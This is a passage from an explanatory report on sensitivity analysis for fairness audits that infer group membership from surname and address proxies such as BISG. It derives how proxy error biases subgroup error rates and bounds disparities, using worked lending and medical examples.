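# Sensitivity analysis for fairness audits when group membership is known only through an error-prone proxy

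## What does a fairness audit measure, and why is group membership often unknown?

A fairness audit checks whether a prediction model performs equally well for different groups of people, usually groups that discrimination law protects, such as racial and ethnic groups. The auditor takes people whose predictions and real outcomes are both on record, splits them by group, and compares the same performance measure across the groups. Hospitals can audit the tools that help them choose patients for treatment, and lenders can audit their credit models.

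The arithmetic is easy when the records include each person's group, but often they do not. The auditor then uses a proxy, an estimate of group membership based on other information such as surname and address, and any error in the proxy carries over into the audit's result.

### The table behind the metrics

Take an invented example, to which later sections return. Of 1,000 people who have a medical condition, a model catches 700 and misses 300. Write $Y=1$ for a person who has the condition and $\hat{Y}=1$ for a person whom the model flags as having it. Everyone in the test data then falls into one of four cells:

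| | Flagged ($\hat{Y}=1$) | Not flagged ($\hat{Y}=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the condition ($Y=1$) | True positive: 700 caught | False negative: 300 missed |
| Does not have it ($Y=0$) | False positive | True negative |

Most models produce a probability, and the user chooses a cut point above which a person is flagged. Moving the cut point moves people between the columns.

The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom the model misses, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. The selection rate is the share of all people whom it flags. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. A disparity is the difference between two groups' values of the same metric.

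The choice of metric matters because each metric compares different people. Selection rates may differ between groups only because the condition is more common in one of them, whereas the false negative rate compares only people who have the condition. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) describe a gap in loan approval rates among applicants who would repay as "disparate opportunity", and a gap in positive predictive value as "disparate benefit of the doubt".

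All these metrics have the same structure. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, write the value of a metric for group $a$ as

$$\nu(a)=\frac{E[\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,h_1h_2]}{E[\mathbf{1}(A=a)\,h_1]}$$

Here $A$ is a person's group, $\mathbf{1}(A=a)$ equals 1 for members of group $a$ and 0 for everyone else, and $E$ is the average over the population. The functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on $Y$ and $\hat{Y}$ and equal either 0 or 1. The function $h_1$ selects the people in the denominator, and $h_2$ selects those among them who count as events.

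| Metric | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | $Y$ | $1-\hat{Y}$ |
| False positive rate | $1-Y$ | $\hat{Y}$ |
| Positive predictive value | $\hat{Y}$ | $Y$ |
| Negative predictive value | $1-\hat{Y}$ | $1-Y$ |
| Selection rate | $1$ | $\hat{Y}$ |
| Error rate | $1$ | $\mathbf{1}(Y\neq\hat{Y})$ |

A result that holds for the general form holds for every row of the table, so the false negative rate can serve as the example for all of them. Audits use the names of these rates less consistently than the table suggests. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), from the professional network LinkedIn, divides false positives by the whole group and still calls the result a false positive rate. Comparing two audits therefore requires checking their denominators first.

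### Why the group is missing from the records

In US consumer credit the main obstacle is legal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, but Regulation B, which implements the Act, also stops them from asking. The regulation comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies. Lenders must collect such data for loans secured by the applicant's home, and many must do so for small-business credit. They may also ask in order to run a special-purpose credit programme, or to test their own compliance, provided they tell applicants that answering is optional. A car lender or a card issuer will usually have nothing. (A 2026 rule, the CFPB's *Equal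 Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, amended the provisions on disparate impact, meaning harm to one group from an outwardly neutral policy, but the ban on asking remains.)

Health care has no such general ban, but its records are also incomplete. Kallus and colleagues cite the cost of collecting the data and patients' fear of discrimination if they disclose their race. *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* reports that 14.91% of entries in the emergency care records of Britain's National Health Service had no known ethnicity. Staff entered "Not Stated" for 7.75% of all entries and "Not Known" for 5.67%, and left 1.50% blank. Ethnicity was unknown more often for younger patients and those who spent less time in the department.

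That pattern is a problem for an auditor who hopes to drop the incomplete records. At six centres in a juvenile arthritis registry, 29% of patients lacked an entry for race and 31% lacked one for ethnicity. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* reports that the missing entries, once staff recovered them, contained a higher percentage of Hispanic or Latino patients and of patients of "Other" race than the entries already on file. An audit of the complete records alone would have covered a different mix of patients.

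A filled-in field can also be wrong. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compares medical records with answers from 4,333 parents and guardians at three US children's health systems. Even after three stages of matching, the records listed the wrong race for as many as one child in five at one system and one in nine at the other two.

Voluntary surveys do not necessarily supply the missing data. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have given their race or ethnicity in its survey. Osoba and colleagues judged this too few for general use, and those who answered may differ from those who did not. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) lists other methods, including inference from observable features, use of characteristics that correlate with group membership, and links to outside datasets. For race and ethnicity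 in the United States, the usual choice is statistical inference from names and addresses.

### How surname and address become a probability

Surnames are informative because groups share them unevenly. In the 2020 census 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). Addresses are informative because neighbourhoods differ in composition. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues developed for health research, combines the two. For a person with surname $s$ who lives in area $g$, the probability of belonging to group $r$ is

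$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{w_r}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad\text{where } w_r=P(r\mid s)\times P(g\mid r)$$

The term $P(r\mid s)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and $P(g\mid r)$ is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. The denominator sums over all groups, usually six, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) estimates the race and ethnicity of a person named Smith who lives in California. Of all Smiths in the 2000 census, 22.22% were Black, and 6.03% of the country's Black population lives in California. Multiplying these shares gives 0.0134. The same products for all six groups sum to about 0.0806, and dividing the first number by this sum, before rounding, gives a 16.61% probability that this Smith is Black. The address lowers the probability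 from 22.22% because California has a smaller share of the country's Black population than of its total population (11.92%). The probability that this Smith is Hispanic rises from 1.56% to 5.37% for the opposite reason. The example uses a whole state for simplicity. When an address is precise enough, the CFPB's real calculations use census block groups, which are much smaller.

The formula assumes conditional independence, meaning that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. The CFPB's example of a failure is a neighbourhood that attracts Black people named Jones more than it attracts Black people in general or Joneses in general. An everyday cause of failure is that relatives who share a surname may live near one another, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. They call the assumption "often implausible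 in practice".

An extension called BIFSG adds the first name. It multiplies each product by $P(f\mid r)$, the share of group $r$ with first name $f$, which assumes that first names are also independent of surname and address within each group. The U.S. Census Bureau had not released data on first names since 1990 until it published *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), which covers 53,615 first names and 156,621 last names.

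Neither method can assign everyone to a group. The surname list that the CFPB used in 2014 covered about 90% of the population, and the agency left people with unlisted names out of its analysis. BISG also identified American Indian and multiracial applicants poorly when the CFPB tried it on mortgage data.

### From probabilities to a group's error rate

Let $\pi_i$ be the proxy probability that person $i$ belongs to group $a$. The weighted estimator puts this probability where the unknown membership $\mathbf{1}(A_i=a)$ should stand, so that each person counts for the group in proportion to it. For the false negative rate this gives

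$$\widehat{FNR}_W(a)=\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,Y_i(1-\hat{Y}_i)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,Y_i}$$

Suppose that in the medical example the average proxy probability for group $a$ is 40% among the 300 people missed and 20% among the 700 caught. The expected number of group members is then 300 × 0.40 = 120 among those missed and 700 × 0.20 = 140 among those caught. The weighted false negative rate of group $a$ is 120/260, or 46.2%. For everyone else, the same calculation gives 180/740, or 24.3%, so the estimated disparity is about 22 percentage points.

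The thresholded estimator first turns each probability into a label. With a cut-off of 80%, a person with an 82% probability of being Black counts as Black, and a person with a 53% probability does not. In the version the CFPB describes, people below the cut-off count as non-members. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) instead defines the estimator to exclude anyone whose probability does not pass the cut-off for any group.

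Labels are convenient because ordinary software takes them as input, but converting probabilities to labels discards information. In the CFPB's mortgage data, an 80% cut-off labelled a quarter fewer applicants as Hispanic than had reported being Hispanic. The CFPB used the probabilities directly in its analyses, and Wastvedt and colleagues also generally prefer them to labels.

### Two meanings of "bias", and two kinds of error

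When a model performs worse for one group, people often call the model "biased", but this report calls the difference a disparity. Statistical bias here refers to the audit, and is the metric's estimated value in a very large sample minus its true value. A statistically biased audit can show a disparity that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

Chen and colleagues give an invented lending example with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The richer neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, while the poorer one has 30 and 70. The lender approves 70% of advantaged applicants in the richer neighbourhood and 20% in the poorer one. It favours disadvantaged applicants at equal income, approving 80% and 30% of them. But because most disadvantaged applicants live in the poorer neighbourhood, their overall approval rate is 45%, against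 55% for the advantaged group, a true disparity of 10 percentage points.

Now suppose the auditor knows only where the applicants live. A cut-off of 50% labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, and the disparity appears to be 46 points. The weighted estimator gives approval rates of 59.2% and 40.8%, a disparity of 18.4 points. This is much closer to the true disparity but still 8.4 points too high, even though the proxy probabilities of 70% and 30% are exactly right for both neighbourhoods.

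Auditing more applicants would not make the weighted estimate more accurate. If each neighbourhood had a million applicants in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 18.4 points. A larger sample does reduce sampling error, the chance variation that comes from auditing some people and not others. In the medical example, auditing 100,000 people who have the condition instead of 1,000 would shrink the sampling error around the 46.2% to about a tenth but leave the statistical bias unchanged. Kallus and colleagues attribute this bias to the split of the data between two sources. The audit data contain outcomes and proxies but no group labels, the census contains proxies and group labels but no outcomes, and nothing links the individuals in one to those in the other.

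A sensitivity analysis makes the assumption about this persistent error explicit. The auditor chooses a range of values for the average error in the proxy probabilities, corrects the metric for each value, and reports the lowest and highest results. The method of Wastvedt and colleagues uses two such averages. For the false negative rate, these are the average error among the people the model missed and the average error among the people it caught.

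## How does error in the proxy bias a subgroup's error rate?

For any metric of the general form, Wastvedt and colleagues define the two average errors as

$$\epsilon=E[\pi-\mathbf{1}(A=a)\mid h_1h_2=1],\qquad \epsilon'=E[\pi-\mathbf{1}(A=a)\mid h_1(1-h_2)=1]$$

When the metric is the false negative rate, $\epsilon$ is the proxy's average error among false negatives and $\epsilon'$ is its average error among true positives. The error for one person is usually large. Someone with a proxy probability of 40% contributes −0.6 if they belong to group $a$ and +0.4 if they do not. But if 40% of a large set of such people belong to the group, the errors average out to zero. So $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ measure how far the proxy misstates the group's share of false negatives and of true positives, and both can be near zero even when the proxy leaves individuals' membership very uncertain. A positive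 value means the proxy overstates the group's share, and a negative value means it understates it.

### The example with the true shares filled in

In the medical example, the average proxy probability for group $a$ is 40% among the 300 people missed and 20% among the 700 caught. Suppose group $a$ actually makes up 45% of the missed and 19% of the caught. Then $\epsilon=0.40-0.45=-0.05$ and $\epsilon'=0.20-0.19=+0.01$.

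The true rate is calculated the same way as the weighted rate, but with true shares in place of average probabilities. Group $a$ has 300 × 0.45 = 135 members among the missed and 700 × 0.19 = 133 among the caught, or 268 in all. Its share of the people with the condition, $p$, is 26.8%, and its true false negative rate is 135/268, or 50.4%. The weighted estimate was 46.2%, so the bias is −4.2 percentage points.

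The proxy's errors for everyone else are equal and opposite, because anyone it wrongly leaves out of group $a$ is counted among the others. Their true rate is 165/732, or 22.5%, so the weighted estimate of 24.3% is 1.8 points too high. The true disparity is 27.8 points, but the audit reports 21.8. Proxy errors of 5 points in one cell and 1 point in the other therefore make the disparity look 6 points smaller than it is.

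### Deriving the formula

Write $\bar\pi$ for the average proxy probability among the missed, $\bar\pi'$ for the average among the caught, and $\nu$ for the false negative rate of everyone together, here 0.30. In a very large sample the weighted rate is

$$\nu_W=\frac{\nu\bar\pi}{p_W},\qquad\text{where } p_W=\nu\bar\pi+(1-\nu)\bar\pi'$$

The denominator $p_W$ is the group share that the proxy implies, 26.0% in the example. Subtracting the average errors from the average probabilities gives the true shares of the two cells, so the true rate is

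$$\nu(a)=\frac{\nu(\bar\pi-\epsilon)}{p},\qquad\text{where } p=\nu(\bar\pi-\epsilon)+(1-\nu)(\bar\pi'-\epsilon')$$

This is the calculation that gave 135/268. To turn it into a formula for the bias, note that $\nu\bar\pi=\nu_Wp_W$, so the numerator of the true rate equals $\nu_Wp_W-\nu\epsilon$. The two denominators differ by $p_W-p=\nu\epsilon+(1-\nu)\epsilon'$. Hence

$$\nu_W-\nu(a)=\frac{\nu_Wp-\nu_Wp_W+\nu\epsilon}{p}=\frac{\nu\epsilon-\nu_W[\nu\epsilon+(1-\nu)\epsilon']}{p}$$

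and collecting the terms in $\epsilon$ gives the theorem of Wastvedt and colleagues:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{(1-\nu_W)\,\nu\,\epsilon-\nu_W(1-\nu)\,\epsilon'}{p}$$

In the example, the first term of the numerator is 0.538 × 0.30 × (−0.05) = −0.0081 and the second is 0.462 × 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.0032. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.0113, and dividing that by 0.268 gives −0.042, or −4.2 points, as before.

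There is a minus sign between the terms because overstating the group among the missed raises its false negative rate, while overstating it among the caught lowers the rate. The first error adds people to both the numerator and the denominator of the rate, and the second adds people only to the denominator.

Everything in the formula except $\epsilon$, $\epsilon'$ and $p$ comes directly from the test data. The derivation shows that the auditor's choice of $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ also fixes $p$, the group's share of the test population, at $p_W-\nu\epsilon-(1-\nu)\epsilon'$, which in the example is 26.0% + 1.5% − 0.7% = 26.8%. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest either treating $p$ as a third unknown or taking it from outside sources, such as published rates of a disease by race. If either approach gives a different value of $p$, the formula no longer agrees with the direct calculation.

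### Which errors add up and which cancel

The table keeps the observed data of the example fixed, so the weighted rate is 46.2% in every row, and varies the errors.

| $\epsilon$ (missed) | $\epsilon'$ (caught) | True share of missed | True share of caught | True rate | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | +0.01 | 45% | 19% | 50.4% | −4.2 |
| −0.05 | +0.05 | 45% | 15% | 56.3% | −10.1 |
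| +0.05 | −0.05 | 35% | 25% | 37.5% | +8.7 |
| +0.05 | +0.05 | 35% | 15% | 50.0% | −3.8 |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 45% | 25% | 43.5% | +2.6 |
| +0.04 | +0.02 | 36% | 18% | 46.2% | 0 |

Errors of 5 points bias a group's false negative rate much more when they have opposite signs, because the rate depends only on the ratio of the group's missed members to its caught members. The ratio changes little if the proxy overstates both numbers, but if it overstates one and understates the other, both errors move the ratio in the same direction.

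The bias vanishes only when both errors are the same fraction of their average probabilities, $\epsilon/\bar\pi=\epsilon'/\bar\pi'$, as in the last row, where the proxy is too high by a tenth of its own average in both cells. Equal errors in percentage points don't cancel, because 5 points is an eighth of 40% but a quarter of 20%. For the same reason, a one-point error among the caught moves the estimate twice as far as a one-point error among the missed. When Wastvedt and colleagues plot the bias for many pairs of $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$, the pairs with no bias lie along a diagonal line.

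The proxy's errors among the missed and the caught are likely to have opposite signs when the proxy and the model are wrong about the same people. Suppose that members of group $a$ who live outside the group's usual neighbourhoods get low proxy probabilities, and that the model also misses them unusually often. The missed then include more members of the group than their average probability implies. If the proxy has the group's total about right, the caught must include fewer than their average probability implies. Wastvedt and colleagues likewise warn that false positive and false negative rates are more biased when errors in the group probabilities correlate with the model's own errors.

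### Why a calibrated proxy is not enough

It would be natural to hope that a good enough proxy makes the problem go away. Chen and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that it does not, for a simpler quantity than an error rate: a group's average outcome, such as the share of its loan applications that a lender approves. They assume that the proxy is calibrated, so that among applicants with the same proxy information $Z$ (say, the same surname and address) the probability $\pi$ equals the group's true share. With $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approved application, the bias of the weighted estimator in a very large sample is still

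$$-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{1}(A=a),\hat{Y}\mid Z)]}{P(A=a)}$$

The covariance measures whether, among people with the same proxy information $Z$, members of the group are approved more often than non-members. It equals $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the gap between their approval rates. The weighted estimator misses this gap because it gives everyone with the same $Z$ the same weight. In effect, it assigns to group $a$ the average approval rate of everyone at that $Z$. The estimate for the group is therefore too low if members are approved more often than that average, and too high if they are approved less often.

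In the lending example from the previous section, the lender approved disadvantaged applicants 10 points more often than advantaged ones in both neighbourhoods, which were 70% and 30% advantaged. The covariance for the advantaged group is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021 in each neighbourhood. Half of all applicants are advantaged, so the bias for that group is 0.021/0.5, or +4.2 points. The bias for the disadvantaged group is −4.2 points. The difference between the two is the 8.4 points by which the weighted estimator overstated the disparity.

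The same bias appears in the terms of Wastvedt and colleagues. Among the 100 applicants whom the lender approved, the average proxy probability of being advantaged is 59.2% and the true share is 55%, so $\epsilon=+0.042$. Among the 100 it refused, the figures are 40.8% and 45%, so $\epsilon'=-0.042$. A proxy that is calibrated for the people in the denominator gets the group's total right, so any excess in one cell is matched by an equal shortfall in the other, and $\nu\epsilon+(1-\nu)\epsilon'=0$. The two errors then add up in the bias formula, whereas errors of the same sign could offset each other, and the formula reduces to $\nu\epsilon/p$.

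In the medical example, if group $a$ truly made up 47% of the missed cases and 17% of the caught cases, it would have 141 + 119 = 260 members, the number the proxy predicts. Its true false negative rate would be 141/260, or 54.2%, and the weighted estimate would be 8.1 points too low.

The weighted estimator is unbiased if group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxy information. Chen and colleagues point out that this holds automatically when a model makes the decision and the proxy uses all of the model's inputs. But BISG uses only surname and address, so it omits the income and credit history that a lender's model normally uses. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) call the condition unsound for most fair-lending work because economic differences between racial groups go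 well beyond what surname and neighbourhood capture.

When the condition fails, the direction of the bias depends on which group has the higher rate among otherwise similar people. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) prove in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that if one of two groups has the higher rate at every combination of surname, place and other observed characteristics, the weighted estimator understates the disparity. They regard this as the usual case, and the understatement can be large. Among North Carolina voters, whose race is on file, the Black and White rates of registration as Democrats differ by 54.6 percentage points. The most popular estimator that relies on BISG alone gives 24.1 points, even though the BISG probabilities were generally well calibrated.

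### Why labels can err in the other direction

The thresholded estimator responds to differences between areas as well as within them. Chen and colleagues isolate the between-area effect with an extreme case, a lender that approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and no one in the poorer one. This lender treats neighbours equally, but 70% of the advantaged group get a loan against 30% of the disadvantaged group, because the advantaged group mostly lives in the richer neighbourhood. The table compares this lender with the one above and with a third that reverses the earlier lender's favouritism. The third lender approves 80% of advantaged and 70% of disadvantaged applicants in the richer neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in the poorer one.

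| Lender | True disparity | Weighted | Thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours equally | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Favours disadvantaged applicants among neighbours | 10 | 18.4 | 46 |
| Favours advantaged applicants among neighbours | 30 | 21.6 | 54 |

For the third lender, the weighted estimate is 8.4 points too low and the thresholded estimate is 24 points too high on the same data. Chen and colleagues also saw the two diverge in real mortgage data.

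To see where the 24 points come from, take the advantaged applicants whom the cut-off labels correctly, those in the richer neighbourhood, as a baseline. The lender approves 80% of them. The labelled group also contains outsiders, whose approval rate differs from the baseline by $\Delta_1$, and it lacks some true members, whose rate differs from the baseline by $\Delta_2$. If $w$ is the share of outsiders in the labelled group and $m$ is the share of true members without the label, the formula of Chen and colleagues simplifies to

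$$\text{bias}=w\,\Delta_1-m\,\Delta_2$$

For the advantaged group, the outsiders are disadvantaged applicants in the richer neighbourhood. Their approval rate is 70%, so $\Delta_1$ is −10 points. The absent members are advantaged applicants in the poorer neighbourhood. Their approval rate is 30%, so $\Delta_2$ is −50 points. Both $w$ and $m$ are 0.3, so the bias is −3 + 15 = +12 points. For the disadvantaged group, the bias is −12 points. The within-area term lowers the estimated disparity, as it does for the weighted estimator, but the difference between neighbourhoods raises it by more, so the estimate is too large.

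A higher cut-off usually strengthens the between-area effect because it leaves more people unlabelled, which raises $m$. A lower cut-off may reduce the bias, but Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as an improvement, because two opposing errors may just happen to offset each other in one dataset.

Labels can also understate a disparity. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) considers a single area in which everyone gets the label of their likeliest group. Within an area, only names can separate people, so differences between neighbourhoods can't inflate the result. If the outcome is unrelated to a person's name once race and area are given, mislabelling mixes the groups and shrinks the disparity. For example, if 20% of the people labelled as members are not members and 10% of those labelled as non-members are, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7. This happens even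 if the underlying probabilities are exactly right. Using labels across many areas combines this shrinkage with the between-area exaggeration, so an auditor can't assume the direction of the bias.

Labels also undercount small groups, because their members' names and addresses often make another group more likely. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) proves that assigning people to their most likely group can produce such miscounts even with a calibrated proxy, unless the proxy identifies everyone perfectly. When there are several groups, *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows for regression estimates that labels can distort some comparisons between groups far more than others. Labels can also make the results look too precise. In Kurbucz's main simulated design, the interval computed from labels was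 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value 1% of the time.

### From approval rates to error rates

Chen and colleagues' covariance formula applies to metrics computed over everyone, such as an approval rate. A false negative rate is computed only over people who have the condition, and a proxy calibrated for the whole population may not be calibrated for them.

Suppose that group $a$ makes up 20% of residents in the north of a city and 50% in the south, and that the proxy, which uses only address, gives exactly these probabilities. Within each half, the condition is twice as common in group $a$ as among other residents, so group $a$ accounts for a third of the patients in the north and two thirds in the south. Each half has 300 patients, and the model flags everyone in the north and no one in the south. Among people with the same address, the model's decision is unrelated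 to group, so the weighted selection rate is unbiased. The weighted false negative rate, however, is biased. Group $a$ has 100 patients in the north, all flagged, and 200 in the south, all missed, so its true rate is 66.7%. The weighted estimator instead assigns group $a$ 20% of the northern patients (60) and 50% of the southern patients (150), which gives a rate of 71.4%.

The formula of Wastvedt and colleagues applies directly to this case. Here $\epsilon$ is 0.50 − 0.667 = −0.167 and $\epsilon'$ is 0.20 − 0.333 = −0.133. With $\nu$ and $p$ both equal to 0.5, the bias is +4.8 points. The two errors partly cancel because they have the same sign, which is impossible for a proxy that is calibrated among patients.

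Wastvedt and colleagues present their theorem as an extension of Chen and colleagues' work to metrics that involve both the prediction and the real outcome. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) had already done part of this in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, extending the covariance result to gaps in error rates by restricting every quantity to the relevant people, such as those with the condition. Their version requires the proxy to be calibrated among those people. When it is, the 2024 formula reduces to $\nu\epsilon/p$ and the two results agree.

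The 2024 formula removes the need for calibration. It holds for any proxy, including hard labels if each person in the denominator gets a value of 0 or 1. It expresses the bias in terms of two quantities that an auditor can reason about: how far the proxy misstates the group's share of the people missed, and how far it misstates the group's share of the people caught. But the auditor now has to guess both $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$, whereas with a calibrated proxy $\epsilon'$ follows from $\epsilon$. Although logic confines each to a range, the auditor cannot determine either one from the test data.

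## How far can the data alone narrow the answer?

To calculate $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$, an auditor would need records that contain each person's true group, outcome and model prediction together, and an auditor with those records would not need a proxy. But the auditor can still rule out some answers using test data without groups and census data without outcomes. An error rate is possible only if some population could have it and also match both sources.

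### Known totals and unknown cells

In the medical example, 1,000 people have the condition. Suppose for now that all the auditor knows about group $a$ is that it includes 260 of them, the number the proxy implies. Let $x$ be the number of these 260 whom the model missed. The totals then fix the rest of the table.

| | Group $a$ | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | $x$ | $300-x$ | 300 |
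| Caught | $260-x$ | $440+x$ | 700 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Four cells are unknown but only three totals are independent, so one number remains free. If $x$ is 120, the group's false negative rate is 46.2%, the same as the weighted estimate. If $x$ is 60, the rate is 23.1%, and if $x$ is 200, it is 76.9%. All three tables have the same totals, so the auditor cannot choose between them.

Kallus and colleagues draw this kind of table for people who share the same proxy information, such as surname and address, and use it to show when a disparity is unidentifiable, meaning that two different values of it fit the distribution of the observable data equally well. A disparity in approval rates is unidentifiable if, for some people, the proxy information determines neither their group nor the decision. The condition for a disparity in error rates is much the same, with the combination of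 prediction and true outcome in place of the decision. Surname and address rarely determine a person's race, and they don't determine whether a model will make a mistake, so practically every real audit meets the condition.

More records of the same kind would not determine $x$, just as they don't remove the statistical bias of the weighted estimator. With 100,000 patients, 26,000 of them in group $a$, $x$ could be anything from 0 to 26,000. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that unlimited data of the available kind would narrow the quantity to a set of values but not to a single value. Election researchers have a similar problem when they know how each precinct voted and who lives there, but not who voted for whom.

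Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate of a disparity "fundamentally spurious" in this setting. The wording is strong, but the point is correct, because a single estimate depends on an assumption about $x$ that neither dataset can confirm. The weighted estimator, for example, assumes that group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxy information, which is enough to fix every cell.

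### Limits from the group's share

The cells of the table can't be negative, and this alone restricts $x$. If group $a$ made up 80% of the 1,000 people with the condition instead of 26%, only 200 of them would be outsiders. At least 100 of the 300 people missed would then have to be members, and at most all 300 would be. The false negative rate for the group's 800 members would therefore be between 12.5% (100/800) and 37.5% (300/800).

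For the general case, keep $p$ for the group's share and $\nu$ for the overall false negative rate, and let $q$ be the proportion of people with the condition who are both missed and in the group. This proportion can't exceed $p$ or $\nu$. The proportion who are missed, in the group, or both is $p+\nu-q$, which can't exceed 1, so $q$ is at least $p+\nu-1$. It also can't be negative. The group's false negative rate is $q/p$, and dividing the limits on $q$ by $p$ gives

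$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p+\nu-1}{p}\right)\ \le\ \nu(a)\ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{\nu}{p}\right)$$

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, named after the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding.

In the running example, $p$ is 26% and $\nu$ is 30%. The lower limit is 0, and the upper limit is 100% because $\nu/p$ is greater than 1. The model missed 300 people and the group has only 260 members, so the model could have missed all of the group's members or none. If the overall false negative rate were only 5%, the range would be narrower, because the group's rate could be at most 0.05/0.26, or 19.2%.

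The limits are least informative for small groups, which are often the reason for the audit. When group $a$ makes up 80% of the patients, the data narrow its rate to a 25-point range, but the rate for the other 20% could be anything from 0 to 100%. The disparity could be anywhere from 37.5 points against group $a$ to 87.5 points against everyone else.

### Splitting people by their proxy probability

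So far the auditor has used the proxy only for a total, but can get much tighter limits by applying the same reasoning separately to people with different proxy probabilities. Suppose that, of the 1,000 people with the condition, 280 have a proxy probability of 80% and the other 720 have one of 5%. The model missed 140 of the 280 and 160 of the 720. These numbers give the same average probabilities as before, 40% among the missed and 20% among the caught. Suppose also that the proxy is calibrated for people with the condition, so that exactly 80% of the 280 and 5% of the 720 belong to group $a$.

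| Proxy probability | People | Missed | Members of $a$ | Fewest missed members | Most missed members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 280 | 140 | 224 | 84 | 140 |
| 5% | 720 | 160 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Both | 1,000 | 300 | 260 | 84 | 176 |

The 280 people in the first row include only 56 outsiders, so at least 140 − 56 = 84 of the 140 missed there are members, and at most all 140 are. The 720 people in the second row include only 36 members, so between 0 and 36 of those missed there are members. Adding the two rows gives a false negative rate between 84/260 and 176/260, or 32.3% and 67.7%. The weighted estimate of 46.2% lies inside this range because it assumes 112 missed members in the first row and 8 in the second.

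The split also determines the direction of the disparity in this example. If 84 members were missed, so were 216 of the 740 other patients, or 29.2%. If 176 members were missed, so were 124 others, or 16.8%. The disparity is therefore between 3.1 and 50.9 percentage points, and group $a$ has the higher false negative rate throughout that range. An auditor could report this direction without assuming anything about how group and outcome are related, although the size of the disparity would remain very uncertain.

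In each row, the gap between the fewest and the most missed members equals the smallest of four numbers: the people missed, the people caught, the members and the outsiders. This is the 56 outsiders in the first row and the 36 members in the second. Together they make 92 people, or 35.4% of the group's 260 members, so the range is 35.4 percentage points wide. A proxy therefore narrows the range if its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because each row then contains few members or few outsiders. Proxy information that predicts the model's mistakes also narrows it, because a set of people whom the model nearly always catches contains few missed people.

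Kallus and colleagues prove that limits of this kind are sharp when there are two groups. Any disparity within the limits could occur in a population that matches both data sources, so narrowing the range requires another assumption or more informative data.

### Probabilities that are right for residents but not for patients

The example assumed that the proxy is calibrated among people with the condition. Census probabilities may not be, as in the earlier example of a city's northern and southern halves.

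The error-rate formulas from Kallus and colleagues require only that the group probabilities be right for everyone with the same proxy information taken together, not separately for those with the condition. The table for each proxy value has four rows (false negatives, true positives, false positives and true negatives). The auditor knows the group's share of all four rows combined, but not its share of the first two, which are the people with the condition.

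This weaker starting point can make the limits useless when the condition is rare. Suppose one resident in ten has it, in both parts of the example. The 280 patients with a proxy probability of 80% then belong to a set of 2,800 residents, of whom 2,240 are members of group $a$ and 560 are not. Anywhere from none to all of the 280 patients could be members. The other 720 patients belong to a set of 7,200 residents with 360 members, so all 160 patients missed in that set could be members while all 560 caught are non-members. The group's false negative rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

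The problem doesn't arise for approval rates or other selection rates, because their denominator includes everyone. For a false negative rate, an auditor needs a very accurate proxy, a condition that is common, or separate information about the group's share of patients.

### Mortgage approvals and warfarin doses

Kallus and colleagues calculated their limits on the disparity for two datasets that recorded race, so that they could compare the limits with the true disparities. One was the public file of US mortgage applications, from which they took 2011 and 2012 applications by White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They used a random 0.1% of these (14,903 applications) as the audit data and estimated the relationship between race and the proxies from the full set. The file has no surnames, so they could not test BISG and instead used the applicant's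 county, income, or both as proxies. It also has no repayment outcomes, so they compared only approval rates.

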